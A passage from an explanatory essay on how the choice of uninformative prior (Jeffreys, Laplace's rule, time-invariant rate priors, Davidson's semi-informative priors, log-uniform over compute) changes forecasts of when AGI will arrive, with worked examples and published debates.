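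Another of their examples has 1,000 categories and only three observations. Suppose the categories are species of bird, and we have seen two birds of one species and one of another. Jeffreys's prior in effect adds half a sighting to every species. These imaginary sightings add up to 500, so the probability that the next bird belongs to one of the two species we have seen is 4/503, or 0.8%. Berger and colleagues recommend adding about 1/1,000 of a sighting to each species instead, which raises the probability to 75%. They write that they know of no example with several unknowns in which they would recommend Jeffreys's general rule.

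### Models with dozens of parameters

Abbott and Machta show how large the resulting errors can be in the kind of model scientists use. They simulated 26 readings of the total activity of a radioactive source containing several elements that decay at different unknown rates. With three decay rates in the model, Jeffreys's prior gave a reasonable fit. With 26 decay rates and the same readings, it pulled the posterior more than 20 standard deviations away from the data. An ordinary bell-shaped prior over the logarithm of each rate did better, although it isn't derived from any general principle.

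Most of the 26 rates have effects too small to detect in the readings, but Jeffreys's prior counts them all equally. Abbott and Machta illustrate the resulting distortion with a long, thin cone in many dimensions. The position along the cone is the one quantity we can measure, and the cone's width represents the combinations of other parameters that we can't. Jeffreys's prior is uniform over the cone's volume, so most of the probability lies towards the thick end. With 26 dimensions, the density along the cone is proportional to the 25th power of the distance from the tip. The chance of being in the half nearer the tip is therefore 1 in 2²⁶, or about 1 in 67 million, although no feasible measurement could detect the difference in thickness that produces this number.

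They instead drop the assumption of endless repetitions and choose the prior that maximises the expected information from the data we will actually collect. This prior leaves out parameters that the data can't reveal, and adding more of them hardly changed its performance. It approaches Jeffreys's prior as the data increase, but in a typical scientific model this could take 10²⁰ repetitions. However, it depends even more on the experiment, since it changes with the number of repetitions as well as the design. It also usually puts all its probability on a limited set of separate values, like the two extreme coins, so it is a strange description of anyone's beliefs.

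Jeffreys's prior can still be useful in models with many parameters. Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz (2023), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression*, studied models that predict a yes-or-no outcome from many variables. They multiplied the likelihood by Jeffreys's prior, found the parameter values that made the product largest, and rescaled them. In a large computer experiment, these estimates had little overall bias, even where the usual method gave no finite estimate. But they used the prior to correct a single best estimate, so the result doesn't show that the prior's probabilities are reasonable.

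### Maximum entropy and its base measure

The maximum entropy principle, which Jaynes developed, selects the most spread-out distribution that fits what we know, so it might seem to avoid the need for a planned experiment. For a finite list of possibilities, entropy measures this spread as the sum of −*p* ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possibility. With no other information, the principle gives them all equal probability.

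For a continuous quantity, the obvious formula is the integral of −*p* ln *p*, but its value depends on the scale. If we calculate it with densities over the side of the cube, the distribution uniform over side has an entropy of 0.69 and the one uniform over volume has 0.26. If we use densities over volume, the figures are 1.18 and 2.08. Each distribution is the more spread out of the two on its own scale. Jaynes therefore changed the formula to

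$$H=-\int p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{m(x)}\,dx$$

where *m*(*x*) is a base measure, a density that represents having no relevant information. When we change the scale, *p* and *m* change by the same factor, so the entropy stays the same. But if we know only the range of *x*, the distribution with the greatest entropy is *m* itself. We have to decide which distribution represents ignorance before we can use the principle, and it can't help us to decide.

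The base measure matters less once we know something substantial. Suppose we learn that the average side of the factory's cubes is 1.5 cm. A base measure uniform over volume already gives this average, so the chance of a side of at most 1 cm remains 12.5%. If the base measure is uniform over side, maximum entropy shifts the distribution towards larger cubes, and the chance falls from 50% to 14%, which almost eliminates the disagreement.

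### Unknowns without a model of the data

Jeffreys priors and reference priors both start from *p*(*x* | *θ*), the probability of the data for each value of the unknown. We know enough to write this down for a coin or a thermometer. The amount of compute needed to train the first AGI, however, is a single unknown number that no instrument measures. It has no Fisher information, and therefore no Jeffreys prior, until someone supplies a model of how some data depend on it. A reference prior would also require us to imagine the first arrival of AGI repeating endlessly, which is hard to do. *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood* (2017) argues that, in ordinary statistics, priors that rely on unlimited data tend to fail when the data carry little information about the quantity of interest, and that assuming unlimited data is itself a kind of prior information.

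A forecaster could supply a model, but the choice of model would largely determine the prior. For example, the forecaster could treat experts' estimates of the required compute as noisy measurements of the true value. Jeffreys's prior is then log-uniform over compute if the typical size of the experts' errors is fixed in orders of magnitude, and uniform if it is fixed in FLOP. The first assumption is much more plausible, but it is a claim about experts. The forecaster could also model the arrival of AGI as an event with a constant hazard rate, which gives a prior over the rate instead of over compute.

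The data could also be the training runs. Suppose AGI appears as soon as a run exceeds some threshold of compute. A failed run then rules out every threshold below its size, but failure was equally certain under every threshold above it. As the threshold varies, the log-probability of the run's outcome has zero slope on both sides of the run's size, so Jeffreys's rule gives no usable prior.

We could instead suppose that the chance of success rises smoothly with the size of the run, and define the threshold as the size at which it reaches 1/2. If developers plan a single run, the data will be one success or failure, like one toss of the bent coin. Each possible threshold corresponds to one value of *p*, the planned run's chance of success. Since Jeffreys's prior is the same on every scale, it must be the one we found for the coin, which gives a 50% probability that *p* is above 1/2. So there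 is a 50% probability that the threshold is below the size of the planned run, whether that size is 10²⁷ FLOP or 10³⁰ FLOP, although the developers' plans are no evidence of how much compute AGI needs.

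## Spreading ignorance over time and research effort

We can model the arrival of AGI without guessing how much compute it needs by treating each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The years that have passed without AGI then count as failed trials, and we need a prior only for the chance of success per trial. The choice of scale still matters, because we have to decide how long a trial lasts and whether to count trials in time or in research effort.

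### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace gave the chance of success per trial, *p*, a uniform prior between 0 and 1. The probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so by Bayes' rule the density after *n* failures is proportional to (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The area under that curve is 1/(*n* + 1), so we multiply by *n* + 1 to make the total 1. The probability that the next trial succeeds is the average of *p* under this new density:

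$$\int_0^1 p\,(n+1)(1-p)^n\,dp=\frac{1}{n+2}$$

After *s* successes in *n* trials, the same steps give a probability of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next trial succeeds. This is Laplace's rule of succession. It is the fraction of successes we would get by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. In Laplace's own example, someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of *N* days should give a probability of (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2) to its rising tomorrow.

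To look further ahead, we multiply the chances that each successive trial fails. Most of the terms cancel, and the probability that the next *m* trials all fail is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}\times\frac{n+2}{n+3}\times\cdots\times\frac{n+m}{n+m+1}=\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, applied this rule to AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). His definition required AGI to cost no more than a human doing the same tasks. He started the count in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a research field, which gives 64 failed years by the end of 2020. The probability of 16 more failed years is 65/81, or 80%, so the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 is 20%.

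Davidson did the calculation mainly to show what was wrong with it. Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, so the scientists at Dartmouth should have put the chance of AGI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten. Even in 1956, anyone who knew how long ambitious research projects usually take would have thought this far too optimistic.

### Years, months and decades

The one-year trial length was also arbitrary. If a trial lasts two years, the first ten years of research contain five trials, and the probability that at least one succeeds is 5/6, or 83%. With one-year trials the probability is 10/11, or 91%, and with one-month trials it is 120/121, or 99%.

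The answers differ because a uniform prior over the yearly chance of success is not uniform over the monthly chance. If the monthly chance is *q*, the yearly chance is

$$p=1-(1-q)^{12}$$

Suppose *q*, the monthly chance of producing AGI, is uniform between 0 and 1. Then there is a 50% probability that *q* is above 1/2, which corresponds to a yearly chance above 99.98%. So someone who spreads probability evenly over the monthly chance gives a 50% probability to a year of research being almost certain to produce AGI, while someone who spreads it evenly over the yearly chance gives this a probability of 0.02%. The chance of not producing AGI in a year is the twelfth power of the chance of not producing it in a month, much as a cube's volume is the third power of its side.

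The disagreement nearly disappears after a long run of failures. Suppose trials last *L* years, and *T* years have passed without success. There have been *T*/*L* failed trials, and the next *t* years hold *t*/*L* more. Putting these numbers into Laplace's rule gives the probability of success in the next *t* years:

$$\frac{t}{T+t+L}$$

The length of a trial affects the forecast only through the *L* in the denominator, which acts like one extra failed trial. In 1956, *T* was zero, so *L* made a big difference to a ten-year forecast. By 2020, *T* was 64, and lengthening the trials from one month to two years would have lowered the 16-year forecast only from 20.0% to 19.5%, while 16-year trials would have lowered it to 16.7%.

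### Priors over a rate

Since nothing favours a particular trial length, we could do without trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, tried to do this for forecasts of any event. They imagine two seismologists who have monitored a region for ten years without recording an earthquake. The first counts the decade as a single failed trial and gives another quiet decade a probability of 2/3. The second counts ten failed yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. Before seeing any data, the first would have given a quiet decade a probability of 1/2, and the second only 1/11.

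Sevilla and Erdil replace the trials with a constant hazard rate, *λ*, the chance per unit of time that the event happens. The probability of no event in *T* years is then *e* to the power −*λT*. They want a prior that is the same whether we measure time in days or in years, and this requires a density proportional to 1/*λ*. It is the log-uniform prior again, for the same reason as with lengths and volumes whose unit is arbitrary. If *S* events have happened in *T* years, the probability of none in the next *t* years is

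$$\left(1+\frac{t}{T}\right)^{-S}$$

For an event that has never happened, *S* is zero and the formula gives a probability of 1 that it won't happen, however far ahead we look. This is because the prior 1/*λ* puts infinite weight on rates close to zero, and a period without the event can't reduce that weight, since we would expect such a period if the rate is close to zero.

Sevilla and Erdil fix this by adding one imaginary event, or "virtual success", to the record. The probability of no event then becomes *T*/(*T* + *t*), which is also what Laplace's rule gives as trials become ever shorter. For AGI this is 64/80, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is again 20%. They recommend adding the virtual success whenever the observation period is fixed in advance, even if the event has happened. If it were added only when no event had happened, a decade with one earthquake would lead to the same forecast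 as a decade with none.

The virtual success amounts to a change of prior. Each observed event multiplies the density by *λ*, and multiplying 1/*λ* by *λ* gives a constant, so the repaired rule starts from a prior that is uniform over the rate. It no longer matters whether we measure the rate per day or per year, since those scales differ only by a constant factor. But it still matters that the prior is uniform over the rate rather than over its logarithm or its reciprocal, the average wait for an event. The Jeffreys prior for the number of events in a fixed period is uniform over the square root of the rate. With that prior, the probability of no AGI by 2036 is the square root of 64/80, which leaves an 11% chance of AGI.

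The table shows the chance of AGI by 2036 under several priors, all updated on the same 64 years without AGI. The last four need limits on the average wait, because otherwise they would put infinite weight on very long waits.

| Uniform over | Limits on the average wait | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| the rate | none | 20% |
| the square root of the rate | none | 11% |
| the logarithm of the rate | 1 to 1,000 years | 9% |
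| the logarithm of the rate | 1 to 10,000 years | 5% |
| the average wait | 0 to 1,000 years | 4% |
| the average wait | 0 to 10,000 years | 0.7% |

Waiting longer without success does little to settle which of these priors to use. Sixty-four years without AGI is overwhelming evidence against an average wait of one year. But that outcome is only about 12% more probable if the average wait is 5,000 years than if it is 500, so the weight given to long waits still depends on the prior.

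Data that include some events are much more useful than data with none. Sevilla and Erdil estimated the chance of another earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in Chile before 2030. Using only the last three such earthquakes, they got 62% with the log-uniform prior and 76% with Laplace's rule. Using the last 14, which go back to 1906, they got 56% and 60%. They warn that their rule gives poor guidance when we have good reason to expect a long wait and haven't yet observed for long.

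### Gott's formula

The physicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula, *T*/(*T* + *t*), without using a hazard rate. Suppose we come across something at a random moment between its beginning and its end. The fraction of its life that has passed is then uniform between 0 and 1. If it has lasted *T* years, it will last at least *t* more exactly when that fraction is at most *T*/(*T* + *t*), and the probability of this is *T*/(*T* + *t*). A search for AGI that had lasted 64 years by 2020 would have a 20% chance of ending by 2036 and a 50% chance of ending by 2084.

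The formula implies that something has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. Davidson distrusts this kind of reasoning, citing the example of a building that has stood for a month. Hardly anyone would expect it to come down within another month, because we know that most buildings last much longer. The rule becomes more reasonable once something has lasted far longer than we first expected, because its age is then better evidence than our original expectation.

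The estimate from Gott's formula also depends on whether we count years or observers. In the discussion of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, one reader proposed assuming that we are a random observer of AI research, rather than that we live at a random moment in it. If the number of observers grows exponentially, half of them live within the last doubling, so the end is probably closer than we would estimate by counting years.

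We can do the same with research effort. Suppose the number of AI researchers grows by 11% a year, Davidson's central estimate. Total researcher-years by 2036 would then be about 5.3 times the total by 2020. If the fraction of the necessary researcher-years completed by 2020 is uniformly distributed, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 1 − 1/5.3, or 81%, compared with 20% if the fraction of the necessary calendar years is uniformly distributed instead.

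### How hard AGI looked in advance

Davidson's main change to Laplace's rule was to replace the 50% chance of success in the first trial with a much smaller number based on history. He called the result a semi-informative prior. It has four inputs: the date when trials begin, the definition of a trial, the first-trial probability, and the number of virtual successes, which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/*N* and there are *v* virtual successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds after *n* failures is

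$$\frac{1}{N+n/v}$$

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* = 2 and *v* = 1. Davidson usually kept *v* at 1, because the estimate fell implausibly fast with much smaller values and hardly fell with much larger ones.

He looked for a first-trial probability in several groups of comparable achievements. He listed 11 ambitious goals that established scientific fields had achieved, in a median time of 75 years. After allowing for the failures missing from the list, he suggested a 25% chance of AGI within a century of effort, which corresponds to 1/300 a year. He suggested a figure below 1/130 based on how rarely technologies have transformed work and society. Well-known mathematical conjectures have about a 1/170 chance of being solved in a given year, although he thought this the least relevant comparison. He considered all these arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100,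 with 1/300 as his central estimate.

With yearly trials and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

$$\frac{16}{299+64+16}=4.2\%$$

The estimate is 1.5% at the lower end of his range and 8.9% at the upper end. Using half a virtual success instead of one lowers the central estimate only to 3.6%, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from 64 years of failure.

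This method also removes the dependence on trial length. Suppose we hold the chance of AGI in the first century at 25% and switch from yearly to monthly trials. There are now 12 times as many trials, but the probability of AGI on the first trial falls from 1/300 to about 1/3,600, and the forecast for 2036 is still 4.2%.

With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the resulting prior is still exactly uniform, but over the chance that AGI arrives within the first 299 years of research. Laplace's rule with yearly trials is uniform over the chance that AGI arrives within the first year. In effect, Davidson used history to set the length of a trial at about three centuries. His forecast is lower than Laplace's because it uses evidence about how long difficult research takes, which a uniform prior over the yearly chance leaves out.

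### Counting researchers and computing power

A calendar year counts the same whether ten people or a hundred thousand are working on AI. Davidson therefore also used two other definitions of a trial. One is a 1% increase in total researcher-years so far, and the other is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system.

He used percentages because equal *absolute* amounts of research gave results he found unreasonable. If each researcher-year counts as a trial and the other inputs are Laplace's, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 20% to 71%. In a field that grows exponentially, most of the prior probability also falls within a period of about 20 years, although nobody in 1956 had reason to single out such a period. Failure also eventually stops lowering the forecast. With 11% annual growth, each new year adds about a tenth of all the research ever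 done, so even after a thousand years without AGI, the chance of success in the next year would still be about 10%.

Davidson also had an argument from economics. Suppose *A* is the level of AI technology and *L* is the number of researchers. A standard model of research says that

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\delta L A^{\varphi}$$

where *δ* is a constant and *φ* describes how past progress affects the productivity of new research. If *φ* is below 1, as data from other fields suggest, we can solve the equation to find that *A* is proportional to the total number of researcher-years raised to the power 1/(1 − *φ*). With *φ* = 0.5, for example, every 1% increase in total research raises the level of technology by about 2%, however much research came before. If each 1% improvement in technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, then so does each 1% increase in total research.

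The second assumption matters most. Davidson noted that one could instead give each *absolute* improvement in technology the same chance, but he thought that impressive breakthroughs don't become more common with each successive 1% of progress. Using percentages instead of absolute amounts means using the logarithm of total research instead of the total itself. His reasons for preferring the logarithm are plausible, but they are judgements about how research works and don't follow from ignorance of when AGI will arrive.

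A different kind of trial needs its own first-trial probability. For researcher-years, Davidson chose one that would reproduce the calendar-year forecasts if AI research had grown at 4.3% a year, the average growth of US research. But he estimated that AI research was growing at about 11% a year, so roughly 2.5 times as many trials happen each year as in a typical field. The 64 years of failure then count as about 159 typical years, and the next 16 years count as about 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 becomes 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, twice the calendar-year figure.

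Changing the first-trial probability can't remove this difference. When we go from years to months, every period contains 12 times as many trials, and we can compensate by making the first-trial probability about a twelfth as large. When we go from years to research or compute, the number of trials in a period depends on how fast the field is growing. For compute, the past and the future also grow at different rates. By Davidson's figures, the compute behind the largest AI system rose by nearly 18 orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020, starting from what one dollar could buy. He expected it to rise by another 3.3 orders of magnitude by 2036 if spending on the largest training run reached $100 million, or by 6.3 if it reached $100 billion. With $100 billion in spending, the 16 years after 2020 would contain more than a third as many trials as the previous 64, compared with a quarter if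 we counted trials in years.

His central figure with compute trials was 15%, an average over four models and both spending forecasts. Two of the models raise this average. One uses a log-uniform distribution over the compute that AGI requires. The other excludes all failures before developers used about as much compute as a human brain uses in two weeks, so the decades without AGI barely affect its estimate.

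### A weighted average of the three kinds of trial

Davidson's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4%, 8% or 15%, depending on whether he counted trials in years, research or compute. He combined these estimates by giving each kind of trial an initial weight of 30%, and the possibility that AGI can never happen the remaining 10%. He then updated the weights on the fact that AGI had not arrived by 2020. With his central inputs, the calendar-year model gave an 82% chance of no AGI by then, and the researcher-year model gave 65%. If we started with equal weights on just these two models, this update would lower the researcher-year model's weight from 50% to 44%.

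The full mixture gave 7.5%, which he rounded to 8%. He got 1% with more cautious inputs throughout and 18% with more aggressive ones. A simple average of 4%, 8% and 13% also gave about 8%. The 13% is the compute figure after he allowed for fewer virtual successes.

Davidson set the weights by intuition. He thought that the models based on research and compute used more information but also relied on more speculation. Equal weights depend on how we list the models, so they aren't a neutral alternative. If we count the four compute models separately and average all six, the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 12%.

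### Whether research is a series of trials

Many readers doubted that research resembles repeated coin tosses. In the comments on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the model, one critic dismissed the model because it implies that each failure leaves the field exactly where it was. The critic argued that ancient Greek inventors could not have made an electric light bulb in centuries of trying, because they lacked the materials and the theory. By the late nineteenth century inventors had both, and success was nearly inevitable. So the chance of success starts at almost zero and rises steeply, and early failures are weak evidence about the chance later.

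A defender replied that Thomas Edison tested thousands of filament materials, each a bit like a lottery ticket, and could have found a good one much sooner or much later. The critic accepted that a constant chance might describe Edison's search, which was short compared with the whole history of attempts to make a light bulb. This seems right, and it is a problem for a model that covers AI research from 1956 onwards.

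Davidson agreed that the assumption is unrealistic but argued that it makes little difference to the forecast. One can start the count later, once success has become possible. He also tried models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, each with its own unknown chance per year. In these models the chance of AGI is tiny at first, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. When he held the chance of AGI in the first century at 25%, the probability for 2036 rose from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. He also pointed out that we can drop the trials and treat the model as a distribution over the total time, research or compute that AGI requires. He thought that other reasonable distributions with similar inputs would change the result by less than a factor of two.

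The results from the models with several achievements depend on not knowing how many remain. If we knew that three independent achievements remained after 64 years of failure at each, and used Laplace's rule for all three, the chance of completing them by 2036 would be 20% cubed, or 0.8%. People who follow AI closely have opinions about what is missing, but Davidson deliberately left such evidence out and did not mean his answer to be a complete forecast. He asked what someone should believe if they had spent the years since 1956 in isolation, hearing only how much time, research and compute had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived.

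### Forecasts since 2021

Six of the 16 years have passed. In a model of this kind, each year without AGI lowers the chance of success in the next. Davidson calculated that his central figure for 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6% if there was no AGI by 2025. At the end of 2026, the calendar-year model with a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a 2.6% chance of AGI by 2036.

Actual forecasts have moved the other way. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of experts and finds that all five shortened their estimates in recent years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, have a median of 2047, slightly earlier than the LEAP experts' 2050. The calendar-year model gives AGI only a 6% chance of arriving by the end of 2050, and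 even the prior that is uniform over the rate gives 26%. The definitions of AGI differ, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. Unlike the person in isolation, who has heard only that AGI is not here yet, forecasters have watched AI systems improve.

Davidson later built a takeoff model, which uses evidence about how compute and better algorithms improve AI. Erdil, who helped to devise the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule, has argued that AGI is still several decades away. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* contrasts his view with Lifland's, whose median was then about 2031. Epoch AI attributes much of their disagreement to how far they trust AI benchmark scores, which none of these priors use, as a measure of progress towards human-level AI.

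## Spreading ignorance over orders of magnitude of computing power

Forecasters who use measurements of AI progress often start with compute, because the largest training runs have grown fairly steadily for about fifteen years and AI systems have improved along with them. Davidson treated each 1% increase in compute as a trial. More commonly, forecasters spread probability over the unknown amount of compute that AGI requires, then use a forecast of compute growth to convert that distribution into one over dates.

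### From compute to dates

Let *R* be the number of orders of magnitude by which the first AGI's effective compute will exceed that of today's largest training run. Let *G*(*t*) be the number of orders by which effective compute will have grown after *t* years. If AGI arrives as soon as a developer has enough effective compute, the chance that it arrives within *t* years is the chance that *R* is at most *G*(*t*). The change-of-variables formula then gives the density over dates:

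$$p_T(t)=p_R(G(t))\,\frac{dG}{dt}$$

The last factor is how many orders of magnitude effective compute grows per year. If the prior over *R* is flat, a year in which effective compute grows tenfold gets four times as much probability as a year in which it grows by 78%, or a quarter of an order of magnitude.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that we know only that *R* is between 0 and 12. Effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year for five years, while developers can still raise their spending quickly, and by a quarter of an order a year after that. It grows by five orders in the first five years and by the other seven in the next 28, so AGI must arrive within 33 years.

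| Uniform over | Calculation | Chance of AGI within five years |
|---|---|---|
| orders of magnitude of effective compute | 5/12 | 42% |
| years until AGI | 5/33 | 15% |
| the raw amount of effective compute | about 10⁵/10¹² | 1 in 10 million |
| orders of magnitude of physical compute | 2.5/12 | 21% |

Physical compute doesn't include gains from better algorithms. The last row shows the result if physical compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year and the 12 orders of magnitude cover the amount AGI will need with whatever algorithms researchers have by then.

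The prior that is uniform over orders of magnitude gives each of the first five years a probability of 8.3% and each later year 2.1%, with a median of nine years. The prior that is uniform over years gives every year 3%, with a median of sixteen and a half. The first five years therefore have a total probability of 42% under the first prior and 15% under the second. This gap comes entirely from the forecast that growth in effective compute will slow down. If effective compute grew at a constant rate, the number of orders of magnitude would be a linear function of time, and the two priors would be identical. If the slowdown came after three years instead of five, effective compute would grow by only 3.5 orders of magnitude in the first five years, and the 42% would fall to 29%.

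A prior that is uniform over the raw amount puts 90% of its probability on the last of the 12 orders, and 44% on the 33rd year alone. Someone who held it would be nearly certain that AGI needs more than 100 billion times today's effective compute, which is strange for someone who claims to know nothing about the amount needed. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that if we are unsure how difficult a problem is, we should not put more than about 30% of our probability between *X* and 10*X* for any difficulty *X*. The raw-amount prior fails this test. The prior that is uniform over orders gives each order 8.3%, and the one that is uniform over years gives no order more than 12%, so both pass. The test is therefore a reason to reject raw amounts, but not to prefer orders to years.

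The upper limit of 12 orders matters as much as the choice of scale. With a limit of 24 orders, the 42% would fall to 21%. A fixed limit also means that each year without AGI raises the chance that it arrives soon. At the start, the chance that AGI arrives in the fourth or fifth year is 2/12, or 17%. After three years without it, nine orders remain and the chance is 2/9, or 22%. Under Laplace's rule, each failure instead lowers the chance that the next trial succeeds. A forecaster who isn't sure of the upper limit should let the density tail off gradually instead of ending it at a particular number. Failure then raises the chance by less, or even lowers it.

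### Limits taken from biology

Forecasters have looked to biology for an upper limit. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute human-level AI would need by comparing it with the human brain and with evolution. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* later reviewed criticisms of the largest of her six estimates, or "anchors". This anchor is the total computation in all our ancestors' nervous systems since the first animals with neurons. If these animals together performed about 10²⁵ FLOP every second for 10¹⁶ seconds, or a few hundred million years, the total is 10⁴¹ FLOP. The smallest anchor, the computation one human brain performs while growing up, is around 10²⁴ FLOP.

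Cotra weighted the six estimates by judgement rather than spreading probability evenly over the 17 orders of magnitude between these anchors. She stated the requirement in terms of 2020 algorithms, then converted it to dates with forecasts of hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress. According to *Biological Anchors*, a review of the debate over her work, she arrived at a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

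The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the whole approach was mistaken. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that he would be interested in an analysis based on power if AI performance improved systematically with power use, if AI showed insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's power consumption, and if no better measure were available. He chose compute over power because he thought it came much closer to meeting these conditions.

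Yudkowsky also argued that evolution's total computation, which he put at 10⁴³ operations, is irrelevant because people design AI so differently from the way evolution designed brains. Karnofsky replied that people can surely use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. He accepted that 10⁴³ might be a poor median but couldn't see how it could be irrelevant.

### Halfway between 10²³ and 10⁴³

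In the comments on Karnofsky's post, a critic asked what would change if Cotra's report had put evolution's total computation at 10⁶⁰ FLOP instead of 10⁴³. A defender replied that the probability of AGI at each order of magnitude would change. With 20 orders of magnitude between current systems and the upper limit, a typical order gets about 5%, and with 40 it gets about 2.5%.

The critic doubted that anyone would apply this reasoning to algorithms in general. It would imply that if a known method takes *Y* times more computation than we have, there is an even chance that a related method takes only √*Y* times more. The defender accepted this as a first guess. If we could achieve something with 10⁴³ FLOP but not with 10²³, the defender would give an even chance that 10³³ would be enough. That figure is the median of a log-uniform distribution between the two limits, while a uniform distribution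 over the number of FLOP would have a median of about 5 × 10⁴².

The critic found this "pretty wild". For some simple tasks we know both how much compute the obvious method takes and the least that any method could take, and the critic saw no sign that efficient methods tend to lie halfway between those limits. Tenfold reductions in compute are common, but a reduction by a factor of 10¹⁰ usually requires a different class of algorithm, and then we can infer little from how much compute the old one needed. The critic also noted that the most likely route to AGI was a larger neural network, which might stop improving long before it reached evolution's total, since evolution's success sets no upper limit on how much compute a neural network needs.

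The defender replied that, in their experience with standard computer science problems such as those about networks, reductions from 10⁴⁰ operations to 10³⁰ seemed routine, often through similar algorithms. The running time of one algorithm was also often a useful guide to that of a very different one. The defender meant the rule only as a starting point for someone who knows just the two limits, and expected other evidence to improve on it.

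Another defender offered a thought experiment. Suppose every country bans training runs more than ten times the size of today's largest, and then someone proves that a run 100 times the size would produce AGI. The ban rules out that run, but we should still expect AGI sooner than before, because ten times may also be enough, perhaps after another decade of research. The critic replied that the example works only because it involves a single factor of ten, which seems right. The thought experiment shows that an upper limit is evidence about requirements a little below it, but not that this evidence extends evenly over 20 orders of magnitude, as the log-uniform distribution requires.

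The defender who proposed the halfway rule also admitted that it isn't fully general. Suppose we could achieve something with $2^{2^{100}}$ FLOP but not with $2^{2^{10}}$. The halfway point on a logarithmic scale is about $2^{2^{99}}$, so the rule puts the topmost exponent at 99, though we know only that it lies between 10 and 100. The defender would instead guess a median of $2^{2^{50}}$. This is close to the halfway point on a scale that takes the logarithm twice, so even the logarithm is the wrong scale for limits this extreme.

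We can also apply the double logarithm to the original limits. The halfway point between 10²³ and 10⁴³ FLOP then moves from 10³³ to about 10³¹·⁴ FLOP, but this answer depends on the unit. If we count compute in units of 10¹⁵ FLOP, the limits become 10⁸ and 10²⁸ units, and the halfway point becomes about 10³⁰ FLOP. The ordinary logarithm gives 10³³ FLOP in either unit, as we would expect from van Fraassen's argument for the log-uniform density. That is a good reason to prefer the ordinary logarithm, although the defender was willing to give it up when it led to a median that seemed absurd.

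The lower limit also rises as developers carry out larger training runs. The language model GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and estimates for its successor GPT-4 go up to 4 × 10²⁵. If we raise the lower limit to 10²⁵ FLOP because no run of that size has produced AGI, the median requirement rises to 10³⁴. The median rises by one order of magnitude for every two that developers add to their largest runs, so the gap between the two still shrinks.

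### "This decade or bust"

The best-known argument for spreading probability over orders of magnitude comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). By AGI he meant a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He had once been sceptical of forecasts that put a lot of probability on AGI arriving in the 2020s, because treating our own time as so important seemed like special pleading. He changed his mind when he decided that we should spread our uncertainty over how many orders of magnitude of effective compute AGI requires, rather than over how many years it will take.

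Aschenbrenner estimated that physical compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year and algorithmic efficiency by another half. His best guess was a total of about five orders in the four years to the end of 2027, slightly more than the two trends add up to, because he thought spending on the largest clusters of chips might rise even faster. He expected more than ten orders over the whole decade. Moore's law, the long-running trend of improvement in computer chips, delivered 1 to 1.5 orders per decade at its peak.

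He did not expect this pace to last. A cluster costing between $100 billion and $1 trillion is close to the most anyone could afford, and after that spending can grow only as fast as the economy. At 2% a year, a tenfold increase would take 116 years. Chip designers can adapt their chips to AI only once, and most of the people who could improve the algorithms will already be working on them. So if the present burst of growth doesn't produce AGI this decade, he thought the wait could be long.

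If every order of magnitude is equally probable, AGI is most likely to arrive in the year when effective compute grows fastest, whatever the upper limit on the compute it might require. In the earlier illustration, a later year could be more likely than an early one only if the prior gave some later order more than four times the probability of an early order. But the chance that AGI arrives this decade depends heavily on the upper limit. Ten orders of growth would give an 83% chance if the prior were spread evenly over 12 orders, and 33% if it were spread over 30. Aschenbrenner gave no upper limit, and he accepted that people could reasonably disagree about the median date depending on how hard they thought AGI would be.

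Aschenbrenner measured progress in orders of magnitude because models get predictably better with each additional order of effective compute. This is good evidence that progress depends on compute more than on the calendar. A forecaster who spread probability evenly over years would have to explain why a year of tenfold growth is no more likely to bring AGI than a year of 78% growth. But the evidence doesn't show that each order is equally likely to bring AGI. Someone who thought the abilities models still lack are much harder to produce than those they already have could accept all of his trends and still put most of the probability on the higher orders.

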